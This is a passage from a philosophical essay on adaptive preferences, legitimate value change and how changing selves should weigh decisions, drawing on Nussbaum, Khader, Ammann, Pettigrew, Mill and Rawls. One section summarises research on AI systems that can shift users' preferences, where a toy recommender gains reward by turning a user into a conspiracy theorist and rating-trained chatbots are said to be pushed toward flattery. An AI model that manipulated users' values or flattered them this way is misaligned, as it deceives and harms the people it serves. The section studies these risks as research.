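Nussbaum rejects two extreme responses to such cases, which she calls subjective welfarism and platonism. Subjective welfarism counts all existing preferences equally, so Jayamma's acceptance of her wage would be a reason to leave it alone. Platonism treats what people want as irrelevant to what is good for them, so it would give no weight to the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and would not have gone back. Nussbaum starts from a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, and gives people's informed desires a supporting role. She thinks governments should secure these capabilities and let people decide whether to use them.

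Critics accuse feminists who work this way of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas of what was proper. Nussbaum answers that tradition and intimidation can manipulate people's wants too, even their wish for basic liberties. This is a fair reply, and it shows that existing wants have no special authority, but it doesn't show that the wants a government programme replaces them with have any more.

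The programme may also have changed beliefs more than values. A woman who learns that dirty water is making her children ill has reason to demand a well, even if she cares about them just as much as before. Jayamma's case is harder to explain this way, because she knew what the men earned but, according to Nussbaum, had no sense that anyone was wronging her.

### Who can tell that a preference is adaptive?

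The philosopher Serene Khader thinks outsiders are too quick to conclude that poor women do not know what is good for them. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she considers a teenage girl who leaves school to marry. The girl may be leaving because the school is violent, or because there are no decent jobs for girls who finish and marriage offers some security. A development agency may instead see low aspirations and try to raise them. If the agency stops the marriage without offering her anything else, it takes away what may be her best way out of poverty.

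Khader also objects to relational theories that treat decent social conditions as part of what autonomy is. People usually defer to someone's choices because they regard her as autonomous. If oppressed people are less autonomous by definition, others have less reason to defer to their choices.

*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes how observers can misjudge other people's lives and preferences. They may think someone prefers her situation when she is only making the best of it. They may miss a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV because she could lose her income and safety if she refused sex with her husband. Or they may mistake a good but unfamiliar life for a deprived one.

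Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preferences but drops Elster's claim that they are unconscious or irrational. She defines them as preferences that conflict with people's basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions bad for it, and that they might well give up in better conditions after thinking them over. She argues that anyone who suspects a group has such preferences should find out by talking with its members, and then work out with them what to change.

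The reviewer doubts that this settles the question of autonomy. Khader rejects the view that these women lack autonomy partly because it encourages disrespectful interventions, but a claim can be true even if people misuse it. The reviewer also asks why Khader calls a preference adaptive when it makes sense given the options. If the girl would stay in school once it was safe and led to a job, nothing was wrong with what she wanted. This suggests that, in practice, we should improve people's options first and then see which preferences remain.

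Researchers disagree about how common adaptation is. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education did so. David Clark, who works on development, thinks the evidence gives the idea only limited support. Khader's worry also applies to Burchardt's finding, since a sixteen-year-old from a poor family may want to study but decide that her family needs her wages.

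Adaptation itself may not be the problem. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, reports that philosophers have reached no consensus on what is wrong with such preferences, and responds to Dale Dorsey, who thinks it is a mistake to focus on adaptation. Dorsey's view fits many ordinary cases. A climber who loses a leg and comes to love chess has adapted her wants to her options, but that is no reason to talk her out of it. Jayamma's wage would be just as unfair if she resented it. So a value can be acceptable even though circumstances shaped it, and what makes some changes of value wrong must be more specific than adaptation.

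### Four tests

Harry Frankfurt looked for the answer in people's attitudes to their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to be free of that want. The second desire is higher-order because it is about another desire. Frankfurt held, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it at this higher level. Franklin and colleagues use the same idea to describe people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not.

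Frankfurt's test explains why curing an unwilling addict seems different from getting someone addicted. But it has trouble with cases where a skilled manipulator changes someone's higher-order desires too, so that she endorses everything she wants. The test also ignores how desires were formed, so it treats two people with the same desires alike, even if one developed hers through years of thought and the other got hers from a hypnotist.

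John Christman therefore made a desire's history part of the test. In his view, a desire is a person's own if she would not object to it on learning how it arose. Suppose Lena discovers that her grandmother praised compassion for animals mainly because the family could not afford meat. If Lena does not mind how she came by her compassion, it is her own by this test. The test also explains why hidden influence seems worse than open influence. Franklin and colleagues cite Colburn's related argument that subliminal methods interfere with autonomy because people who don't know what caused a preference cannot correctly understand why they have it.

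A manipulator could still make the victim approve of the manipulation. For example, a convert may know everything the sect did to him and be grateful for it. Christman anticipates this by requiring that nothing in the value's history has impaired the person's ability to reflect. But the convert's own opinion cannot settle which influences impair reflection and which only inform it, so the test needs an independent account of manipulation.

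Cass Sunstein calls an attempt to change behaviour manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) gives a longer list of things that can make influence wrong. The influencer may hide the purpose or the method. For example, people may know that a video site wants to keep them watching but not know how it does so. The influence may cause harm, invade privacy or serve someone else's interests. It may remove options or make them harder or more expensive to choose. It may also happen without consent, bypass reason or be too strong to resist.

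Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say that influence is acceptable unless it has a property that makes it wrong. They list such properties but do not claim that the list is complete. Most of the properties can also be found in innocent influence. An employer makes an offer conditional on turning up for work. A robot that helps stroke patients exercise may hide how far they still have to go, because that helps them recover. The list is therefore more useful for identifying influence that might be wrong than for deciding whether it is.

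The item about bypassing reason is the most problematic. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues include repetition, group pressure and appeals to emotions such as fear under it. But Lena's grandmother repeated herself and got angry, and Rigoli and Lennon describe how children learn many of their wants by copying others. If every influence that bypassed reason were wrong, hardly anyone would have acquired their values in an acceptable way. A more plausible standard is that when people absorb a value without reasoning about it, they should be able to examine it later.

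A fourth test is whether the person had reasons she could weigh. Philosophers often treat rational persuasion as the clearest example of acceptable influence. However, reasons can be bad, and the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had little chance to check the claims they heard. So the reasons should be honest, and the person should have time to weigh them.

People can also lack full reasons for acquiring a value they do not yet have. Someone who has never enjoyed jazz can't cite its beauty as her reason for learning to like it, because she doesn't hear that beauty yet. Agnes Callard calls the reasons she does have "proleptic", meaning that they rest on a faint, anticipatory grasp of something good. A test that required full reasons beforehand would rule out much of what people do to educate themselves.

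### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann argues that a change of values can be legitimate or illegitimate whatever the new values are. She gives the example of three people who come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert a friend took him to, but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and eventually loves jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a video site's recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, starts to offer videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, reads books on jazz and goes to concerts.

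All three end up with the same harmless love of jazz, so any difference between them must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann proposes two connected criteria: how far the person determined the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel chose each step and could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology in ways that left her little control.

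Ammann does not think the criteria settle Finley's case. Finley merely watched what came next, with no inkling that jazz might be worth pursuing. The company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such sites can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back and stop. But this influence is much weaker than what the cult did to Elsa. Ammann concludes that the case has elements of both legitimate and illegitimate change, and that self-determination cannot fully explain what makes a change legitimate. She presents her account as a starting point and leaves open whether legitimacy comes in degrees.

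More facts about Finley would help. If Finley took a week off, noticed no craving and went back out of interest, the change looks much like Daniel's. If Finley tried to cut down and kept failing, it looks more like Elsa's. Ammann's criteria at least identify the relevant facts, but someone who never tries to stop may not find out whether they can.

One objection is that people absorb the values of a new group all the time, and nobody complains. Someone who takes a job among lawyers or moves to another country at first only imitates the people there, but after a few years shares their values. The Polish migrants in the study that Steinert describes probably didn't plan how their values would change, or have any idea which values they would come to hold. By Ammann's criteria they resemble Finley more than Daniel. If Finley's case is doubtful, so are many ordinary changes in people's values.

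Moving to a new country differs from watching a video feed. A migrant's neighbours want different things from him, so their influences partly cancel out, and none of them adjusts what he sees minute by minute to hold his attention. He can also see where the pressure comes from. But a small, close village may have none of these advantages. The objection seems right that most acceptable changes of value fall well short of Daniel's. Self-determination is better understood as an ideal that a change of value can approach to different degrees than as a condition that every acceptable change must meet.

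The other objection is that a thoroughly manipulated person may also approve of the change. If Elsa now loves jazz, is grateful to the cult and says she could leave whenever she liked, she gives the same answers as Daniel. The women in Andhra Pradesh also said they would not go back, but their approval alone cannot show that the government treated them well. (Whether an earlier or later self should judge a change is a separate problem.) There is also evidence beyond their own opinion. They could see whether their children were ill less often, and the programme did not need to drug them or cut them off from anyone who disagreed. An investigator could in principle find out whether the cult allowed Elsa such checks without asking her whether she approved.

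Some good changes also cannot be stopped midway, and this may make them safer. A drinker, for example, may ask a clinic to ignore him if he later begs to leave. He chose the process beforehand, but he cannot change course during it. Ammann resists allowing every change that a person's idealised self would approve of, because there may be several such selves and nobody knows what they would approve of. She accepts that her standard would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She keeps the standard because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

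### Stopping people from changing

Ammann thinks it can also be wrong to obstruct a legitimate change of values. A society that arbitrarily stopped people like Daniel from exploring jazz would take away part of their freedom to decide how to live. People have often been mistaken about what is valuable, so they have reason to keep the freedom to change their minds and to grant it to others.

Failing to help someone change is different from obstructing them. A village does not wrong Daniel by lacking a jazz club, but it does wrong him if it forbids him to travel to the next town. Many cases fall in between, such as an employer whose hours leave him no free evenings. Obstruction is also hard to detect because it may leave no one dissatisfied. A man who has never heard jazz does not miss it, and he would easily pass Frankfurt's test.

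People can become less able to revise their values without anyone intending it. Ammann adapts C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure of it. Suppose a student values learning, and her school sums up her learning as a grade average. What people value directs their attention, so as she comes to value the average, she notices whatever affects her grades and overlooks the rest. She stops reading books outside the syllabus, where she might have discovered that she cared more about wisdom or curiosity than marks. Since she no longer encounters anything that would reveal the mistake, she cannot correct it. Ammann accepts that measures are useful, because grades let a school compare work in mathematics and history, but she worries that they make it harder to revise the values they stand for.

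She expects AI to strengthen this effect. In one of her examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If it recommends only things that fit his existing values, he is less likely to find anything that would change them. A designer who just promises to leave people's values alone cannot avoid both the risk of changing someone too much, as Finley's software may have done, and the risk of keeping someone too much the same, as George's may.

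### If no design is neutral

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend this point to AI systems and other interactive technology. Any design makes some actions easier and others harder, and so affects what people learn to do and eventually what they want. Even asking about a preference can shape it. In a well-known experiment, people were more favourable to a medical treatment when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers are responsible for how a system shapes its users' preferences, as well as for whether it gives them what they ask for.

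Kanwal and Tran's evidence shows that design affects people, but much of it does not concern values. They cite an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. A person's mood or polarisation may change without affecting their lasting standards. The fact that no design is neutral also does not mean that all designs are equally intrusive. Kanwal and Tran accept this, and say that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows.

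They propose five constraints. A system should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper commitments. She should be able to endorse the result when she looks back on it. The system should limit how much and how fast it changes her preferences, and should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on change is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose Finley's interest in jazz would stay at 2 out of 10 without the recommendations, but reaches 3, 5, 7 and 8 over four weeks with them. The gaps of 1, 3, 5 and 6 add up to 15. If the designers allow a total of 12 and no more than 4 in any week, the system breaks both rules, even if Finley is delighted. Kanwal and Tran intend the weekly rule to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from where the person would otherwise have been.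 It would therefore allow a jump of four points overnight but forbid a drift of five points over ten years.

Elsa's cult shows why several constraints are needed. Elsa endorses the result when she looks back, and her wants no longer conflict because the cult aligned them all. She may not have false beliefs either, since loving jazz does not require any. Only the limit on change and the requirement to keep options open would clearly count against the cult.

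Whether a change is acceptable then depends on the baseline for comparison. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be best compared with a human tutor, since a good tutor is supposed to change students. They also admit that comparing with no intervention fails when a person's existing path already involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Under that comparison, the programme in Andhra Pradesh might have exceeded the limit because it succeeded. Kanwal and Tran offer their constraints as one possible set and leave the thresholds open, so anyone using their mathematics still has to make the moral choices it sets out.

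### Public health and civic education

Societies already accept a good deal of deliberate preference shaping. Kanwal and Tran point out that public health agencies try to change people's wish to smoke, on the grounds that addiction, misinformation and exposure helped create it. They also cite a tradition going back to Aristotle, who thought moral education should train desires through habit. Modern democracies expect institutions to foster fairness, tolerance and civic participation.

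An anti-smoking campaign does fairly well on the four tests. Many smokers want to be rid of their craving, the health agency states its purpose openly, and its main claims are true. But warnings often rely on fear, and tobacco taxes make smoking more expensive, so the campaign also uses methods from Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues' list. Most people forgive this because they think health matters. They would be less forgiving if a tobacco company used equally frightening pictures to warn smokers that they might gain weight if they quit, even if every word was true. So people judge influence partly by whether the new preference is good for the person being influenced, and they don't separate process from content as cleanly as Ammann does.

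Whether civic education is acceptable depends even more on its content, because schools cultivate tolerance before pupils can give informed consent (whether adults may do this to children is a separate question). The Chinese textbook reform that Cantoni and colleagues studied was also civic education. Defenders of teaching tolerance can answer that it prepares pupils to listen to opponents, including opponents of what the school teaches, whereas the new textbooks made students think better of the government that issued them. The difference is real, but it depends on how teachers behave. If a school punishes pupils for questioning tolerance, they have no more chance to reconsider what they were taught than the students who had to learn from the new textbooks.

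## Should the earlier or the later self judge a change of values?

Before she met the cult, Elsa might have dreaded a life devoted to jazz, but now she would dread a life without it. The change was a disaster by her old values and wonderful by her new ones, because a change of values also changes the standard by which a person judges it. The drugs and the pressure give an outsider some reason to side with the earlier Elsa, but a person's earlier and later selves can also disagree when nobody has done anything wrong.

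Suppose Lena is thirty and deciding whether to have a child. She treasures her evenings with friends and would have to give up most of those evenings if she became a parent. Several of those friends once felt as she does, had children anyway, and now prefer an evening with their child to an evening with her. She thinks she would probably change as they did. Her current values favor not having a child, but the values she would come to have favor having one, so she has to decide which to choose by.

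### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul drew attention to such decisions in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that some experiences teach a person what they are like in a way nothing else could, as a first taste of Vegemite does. Some also change her core preferences and life plans. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and her standard example is becoming a parent. In another of her examples, Dracula offers someone the chance to become a vampire. Paul (2019) points out that a person won't know what being a vampire is like, even if she has learned as much as any human can.

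People usually decide by considering how likely each outcome is and how good it would be. Paul argues that Lena can't do this, because she can't say how good motherhood would be for her until she knows what it is like. Elizabeth Harman replies that someone who has brought up a much younger sibling already knows a good deal about being a parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul answers that such a person has already gone through the transformation. This saves the definition, but it means parenthood may transform fewer people than Paul's example suggests.

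Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa offer a different reply. They imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw. It would be reasonable to look, and Lena might likewise trust her friends' reports that they love being parents. Paul objects that an authentic choice has to rest on the value Lena herself gives the experience, so other people's ratings can't replace hers. Even if Lena trusted the reports completely, another difficulty would remain, because her friends rate parenthood by the values it gave them. They can tell her how much she would probably love being a mother, but not how far that love should count now, when she doesn't yet feel it.

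### Aspiration

Agnes Callard thinks that people rarely change in one leap, and her book *Aspiration* (2018) describes becoming a parent as a gradual process. Thomason's review of the book, also titled *Aspiration*, describes how people imagine parenthood, read about it and spend time with children to see what it would be like. Deciding to go ahead is only one step in a longer change. Lena might look after her niece on Saturdays, at first out of duty and with only a dim sense that there is something in it to love. Callard would call her reasons proleptic.

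This partly removes the conflict between the two selves. An aspirant knows that she understands the value poorly and is trying to understand it better, so she already treats her later self as the better judge. DemystifySci's *Become your future self* quotes Callard as writing that aspirants are "characteristically needy people", who depend on parents, teachers and coaches because they can see that their own ideas of value are insufficient. This dependence is risky because someone who defers to a value she does not yet understand must rely on whoever teaches it. Elsa may have aspired to love jazz as sincerely as Daniel did.

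A critical review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants respect what they pursue but do not desire it. That would be an odd description of Lena if she had started to look forward to Saturdays. But even if Callard describes aspirants correctly, many people do not aspire to the values they end up with. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. Even if the older man is content, the younger one sees that contentment as a sign of corruption.

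### Giving both selves a vote

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a kind of group made up of her selves at different times. The present self decides for the group, scoring each option by a weighted average of how much each self who would exist under that option values it.

Suppose childlessness is worth 6 to Lena now and would still be worth 6 to her later, because her values would not change. Parenthood is worth 4 to her now but would be worth 9 once she was a mother. If the present self has weight *w*, a number between 0 and 1, the later self has the remaining 1 − *w*. The scores are:

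- childlessness: 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6
- parenthood: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

Parenthood wins if 9 − 5*w* is greater than 6, so *w* must be below 0.6. If both selves count equally, parenthood scores 6.5 and Lena should have the child. If the present self has a weight of 0.7, parenthood scores 5.5 and she should not.

Lena may also be unsure how she would change. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that motherhood would leave her values as they are, and it would still be worth only 4 to her. Its expected worth to her later self is then 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. Parenthood now scores 8 − 4*w*, so it wins only if *w* is below 0.5. Surveys of how parents' values change could help estimate the 20 per cent figure, but they cannot determine *w*.

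### What could fix the weight?

Two of Pettigrew's cases suggest that the later self should not get all the weight, even though she is the one who has to live with the result. In one, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the danger will pass. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she would not exchange it for the healthy one she could have had. She can predict that she will be glad she conceived now, yet she plainly seems to have reason to wait.

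Cheragh has the opposite problem. She wants to write a novel that would meet her present standards, but writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. So a later self may approve of whatever the earlier self chose, or regret it whatever she chose, and in both cases the later self's judgment alone can't settle which choice to make.

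Another possibility is to weight each set of values by how long the person holds it. Lena might be a mother for fifty years, so her present values would hardly count. But this rule would also favour almost any lasting change that left someone content, including Elsa's if the cult kept her for life.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short post on Open for Debate, Pettigrew argues that the present self has something like a moral duty to give some weight to future selves, because her decisions affect them. She may perhaps give her own values a bit more weight. He admits that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". If 0.5 and 0.7 are both permissible weights, Lena can reasonably choose either to have the child or not to.

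The preferences of past selves may also deserve weight. Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music. She gave up time with friends to practise, and worked hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics, using the university place she earned through that earlier work. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Few people would blame Roshni for letting that hope influence her. He concludes that someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves should give their preferences some weight.

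But Roshni's grandmother never changed her mind, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew answers that Blandine's past selves did not change their minds either. Each kept its values for as long as it existed, and then another self took over. This answer works only if a person is a series of selves. If Blandine is one continuing person, she had the authority to give up music, and there is no other self to feel cheated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from Paul. She thinks Lena's decision is hard because the future mother would be Lena herself, so it is inappropriate to treat one's future self as a third party.

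### Can the two selves' scores be compared?

The example also assumes that the mother's 9 and the present Lena's 6 are on the same scale. If the mother's 9 were worth only 5 on the present Lena's scale, parenthood would score 4*w* + 5(1 − *w*), or 5 − *w*, which is below 6 whatever the weight.

Pettigrew measures how much someone values an outcome by the risks she would take for it. Suppose Lena's worst outcome scores 0 and her best scores 10. If she is indifferent between childlessness for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, childlessness scores 6. After becoming a mother, she could score parenthood the same way. But the numbers at the ends of each scale are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the method can compare wants only within a single self.

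The simplest remedy is to assume that the worst outcome is equally bad for both selves and the best outcome equally good. Pettigrew rejects it because a person could then make ordinary things, such as a lemon ice cream, more valuable by imagining a worse form of torture. If Lena became a mother, her new worst outcome would be the death of her child, and under this rule every other part of her life would seem to have improved.

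Another remedy is to find something the two selves value equally. Lena might say that motherhood didn't change how much she likes chocolate and lemon ice cream. But a full description of an outcome includes whether she has a child, and she now values every outcome with a child more than she used to. At best, the gap in value between chocolate and lemon has stayed the same. That gap can be used to fix the size of a point on the mother's scale, but not where her zero lies. The zero matters because the mother exists only if Lena has the child, so adding 3 to all the mother's scores would raise the score for parenthood and leave childlessness at 6.

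Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change in value over time with a gap in value between two outcomes. Suppose Lena used to value a childless life in her village at 6, parenthood at 4, and a childless life in a city she dislikes at 1. As a mother, she might judge that parenthood has risen by the gap between those two childless lives, 5 points, so she now values it at 9. One more such judgement, about a different outcome, fixes the rest of the scale.

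This method asks only for comparisons that people can plausibly make, but it relies on the later self's memory of how much she used to care. A mother may well remember her old evenings with friends as emptier than they were. The present Lena also has to guess what that mother would say. Paul's broader criticism is that such comparisons are difficult, as research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests. So the figure of 0.6 is exact only because the example used exact numbers. The method is more useful for showing Lena what her decision depends on than for making it.

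### When an adviser can change the judge

Lena makes her own choice, but the problem is more serious when someone else acts on a person's behalf and can change what that person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems in this position.

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a set of possible cognitive states for the person, which include beliefs and moods as well as values. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. The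 agent's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another, which changes the reward function used to evaluate the agent. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary outlook. Ordinary Bob gives a step 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 if it does nothing and 100 if it shows him one. Suppose he starts with his ordinary outlook and there are three steps:

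| Preferences used to score every step | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's current preferences at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's final preferences | 30 | 300 |

If his current preferences count, the system should convert him, because he hates the first step but enjoys the next two enough to make up for it. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have this kind of incentive. If his final preferences count, the system should convert him even when there is only one step, because he approves afterwards. They think judging by final preferences resembles the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which may reward flattery.

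Judging by Bob's initial preferences seems to give the right result only because of where he started. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, feeding him more theories would score 300 by his initial preferences, and stopping would score −300. Even if he recovered by chance and asked the system to stop, it would still score best by drawing him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Acting on a person's initial preferences can also cause those preferences to change. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his first ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

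A weighted average doesn't solve the problem. With weight *w* on Bob's initial preferences and the rest on his final ones, conversion scores 300 − 600*w*, which exceeds 30 whenever *w* is below 0.45. Most people would object to converting him whatever the value of *w*.

Yet many people would approve of influencing someone in another case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge while she is tired but is glad of it once she has energy. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly the same rewards as Bob, so any formula that uses only those rewards must give the same answer for both. If it would be right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, the reason must be something other than the rewards. It could be how the change comes about, which criteria for a legitimate process are meant to assess.

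Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria in all. Besides the three in the table, they consider:

- the preferences the person would have had at each step without the system;
- current preferences, on condition that the system does not alter how they develop;
- current preferences, looking only one step ahead;
- one set of preferences that someone has chosen as the correct one, such as idealised values;
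- acting only in ways that every self the person could become considers at least as good as doing nothing, and choosing an efficient option among those.

Carroll and colleagues find that every criterion either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. The last criterion is the safest, but it forbids the trainer to nudge Diana at all, because tired Diana objects. The examples are tiny and invented, so they prove that each criterion can fail but don't show how often it would. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

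Kanwal and Tran's more recent constraints include a rule about factual beliefs, which distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. The rule counts against the conspiracy theories but not the exercise, because it uses a fact that is missing from the rewards. Their limit on change would not distinguish the cases, because both people's preferences move equally far.

### A society that approves of whatever it has become

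Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended to groups by replacing one person's preferences with the combined preferences of a society. Suppose a country has to choose between schools that teach self-reliance and schools that teach obedience to elders. Today's adults value the first at 6 and the second at 5, but pupils at either kind of school will grow up to value their own education at 9.

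With weight *w* on today's adults, self-reliance scores 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 3*w*, and obedience scores 9 − 4*w*. Self-reliance wins at any weight above zero. Because the pupils would approve either way, their approval cancels out, and the slight preference of today's adults decides the matter even if they have almost no weight. (Whether they are entitled to decide for people not yet born is a further question.)

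The result changes if obedience makes pupils more fervent, so that they would value their education at 10. Obedience then scores 10 − 5*w*, which is the higher score whenever *w* is below 0.5. A society that gave most of the weight to its future members would then have a reason to choose whichever upbringing produced the most enthusiasm, regardless of what people became enthusiastic about.

Later approval is evidence that a change was good only if people would have disapproved had it been bad. Older East Germans' support for a generous state, for example, is weak evidence that such a state was good for them, because decades of living under one might have led them to support it either way. People who have lived under two systems can compare them, but they may also have adopted the values of the place they moved to, as the Polish migrants to Britain did.

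Asking again later does not solve this. Carroll and colleagues note that even if a system periodically relearned Bob's preferences, he might want to remain a conspiracy theorist once he had become one. Similarly, if a country voted on its schools in every generation, voters could endorse the kind of education they had received each time, unless some of them had been educated differently.

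## Why should each person form their own values?

If every school in a country teaches obedience, nobody there can tell the next generation what a different upbringing is like. John Stuart Mill thought avoiding this kind of uniformity was a good reason to let people live in different ways. Later liberals have also argued that people need to be able to correct mistakes, that a self-directed life is valuable, and that it is dangerous to give anyone power over what others want. These arguments have different implications for children, communities and the state.

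### Mill's experiments in living

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), starts from the fact that people make mistakes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- People are often wrong about how to live, and most of their truths are half-truths.
- The best way to find out what a way of life is worth is for someone to try it.
- People also differ, so a life that suits one person may stifle another.
- Adults should therefore be free to try different lives at their own risk, as long as they do not injure others.

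Mill thinks young people should learn what earlier generations found out, and he treats custom as evidence of what experience has taught. But he gives three reasons why an adult shouldn't follow a custom merely because it is one. First, the experience behind it may have been too narrow, or people may have misread it. Lena's village might believe that everyone needs meat because the only villagers who ever went without it were starving. Second, the custom may suit most people but not her. Third, even if it suits her, copying it gives her no practice in judging, and Mill thinks judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use.

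Experiments in living are better at exposing bad ways of life than at ranking good ones. Apparent successes are hard to interpret, because a man who joins a commune and loves it ten years later may have found a good life, or he may have come to like what he had. The people who join also already found the idea attractive. Failures are easier to recognise, because people fall ill or leave, or their children refuse to carry on.

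Mill's historical evidence is weaker. He credits Europe's progress to the variety of its classes and nations, and claims that China stood still for thousands of years because it made its people alike. His account of China is a caricature. Even if it were accurate, Europe and China differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show what effect variety had.

The argument also supports variety more than it supports individual choice. Ten monasteries with ten different rules would be ten experiments, even if no monk had any say in his rule. To defend individual choice, Mill also needs his claim that people develop by choosing. He knew that some would reject this claim. He describes a Calvinist view on which self-will is humanity's great offence and the only ability a person needs is that of surrendering to God. His argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already value self-development.

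### Being able to correct one's mistakes

John Rawls tried to defend the same freedom without relying on an ideal of character. In his 1981 lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, he attributes two capacities to citizens. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which includes a person's final aims, her attachments to people and groups, and her religious or philosophical view of the world.

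To work out what terms would be fair, Rawls imagines representatives who choose principles for a whole society without knowing the social position or the conception of the good of the people they represent. Lena's representative, for example, doesn't know whether she is a vegetarian, a butcher or a nun, or whether she will stay one. If he let the state promote a single way of life, he would put hers at risk. He therefore asks for what almost anyone needs to pursue their aims and to reconsider them, such as freedom of conscience, opportunities and income, which Rawls calls primary goods. Eamonn Callan (2016) says these goods sustain people's ability to choose their ends and to revise them if they come to think they chose wrongly.

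Rawls also has a reason for being stricter with the state than with a church or a club, which people can leave. He models society as something people enter by birth and leave by death, so someone who dislikes its terms can only comply resentfully or revolt. He thinks free people will keep disagreeing about how to live, and that only a state using its power autocratically could end this disagreement.

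The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gave a more direct argument in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989). People want lives that are good, not just lives that match their present beliefs, which may be wrong. But someone else cannot improve a person's life by steering it according to values she does not share. She therefore needs to be free both to live by her convictions and to question them.

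The argument depends on the claim about steering. Without it, the possibility of error would be a reason to defer to whoever judges best, who might not be Lena. A wise abbot could notice her mistake years before she did. On Kymlicka's view, the abbot may advise her but not force her, because prayers that she thinks are empty do her no good. This is convincing for prayer but less so for clean water, which benefits people whether or not they see the point of it. People may also come to share the values of those who steered them, as Elsa came to share the cult's. So the argument shows that people should persuade rather than compel, but not that anyone should reflect alone.

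Some people, such as a novice who vows lifelong obedience, do not want to keep their values open to revision. Rawls can answer that his account of citizens applies to politics and is not an ideal for personal life. On this view, the law must let the novice leave the monastery, but he does not have to consider leaving.

Critics have also accused liberals of ignoring how much people depend on their society. Kymlicka (2016), in *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On*, agrees with Charles Taylor that people become able to choose only in a certain kind of society and culture. He denies that this counts against liberalism, because a liberal state can protect the culture that gives people their options. He thinks the state should protect what he calls the structure of the culture but let members change its character. In Lena's village, that might mean paying for a school in the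 local language while letting households give up the pig feast.

Kymlicka concedes that he did not explain precisely how a culture's structure differs from its character. The difference matters to anyone who thinks the village would not be worth protecting without the feast.

### Autonomy as part of a good life

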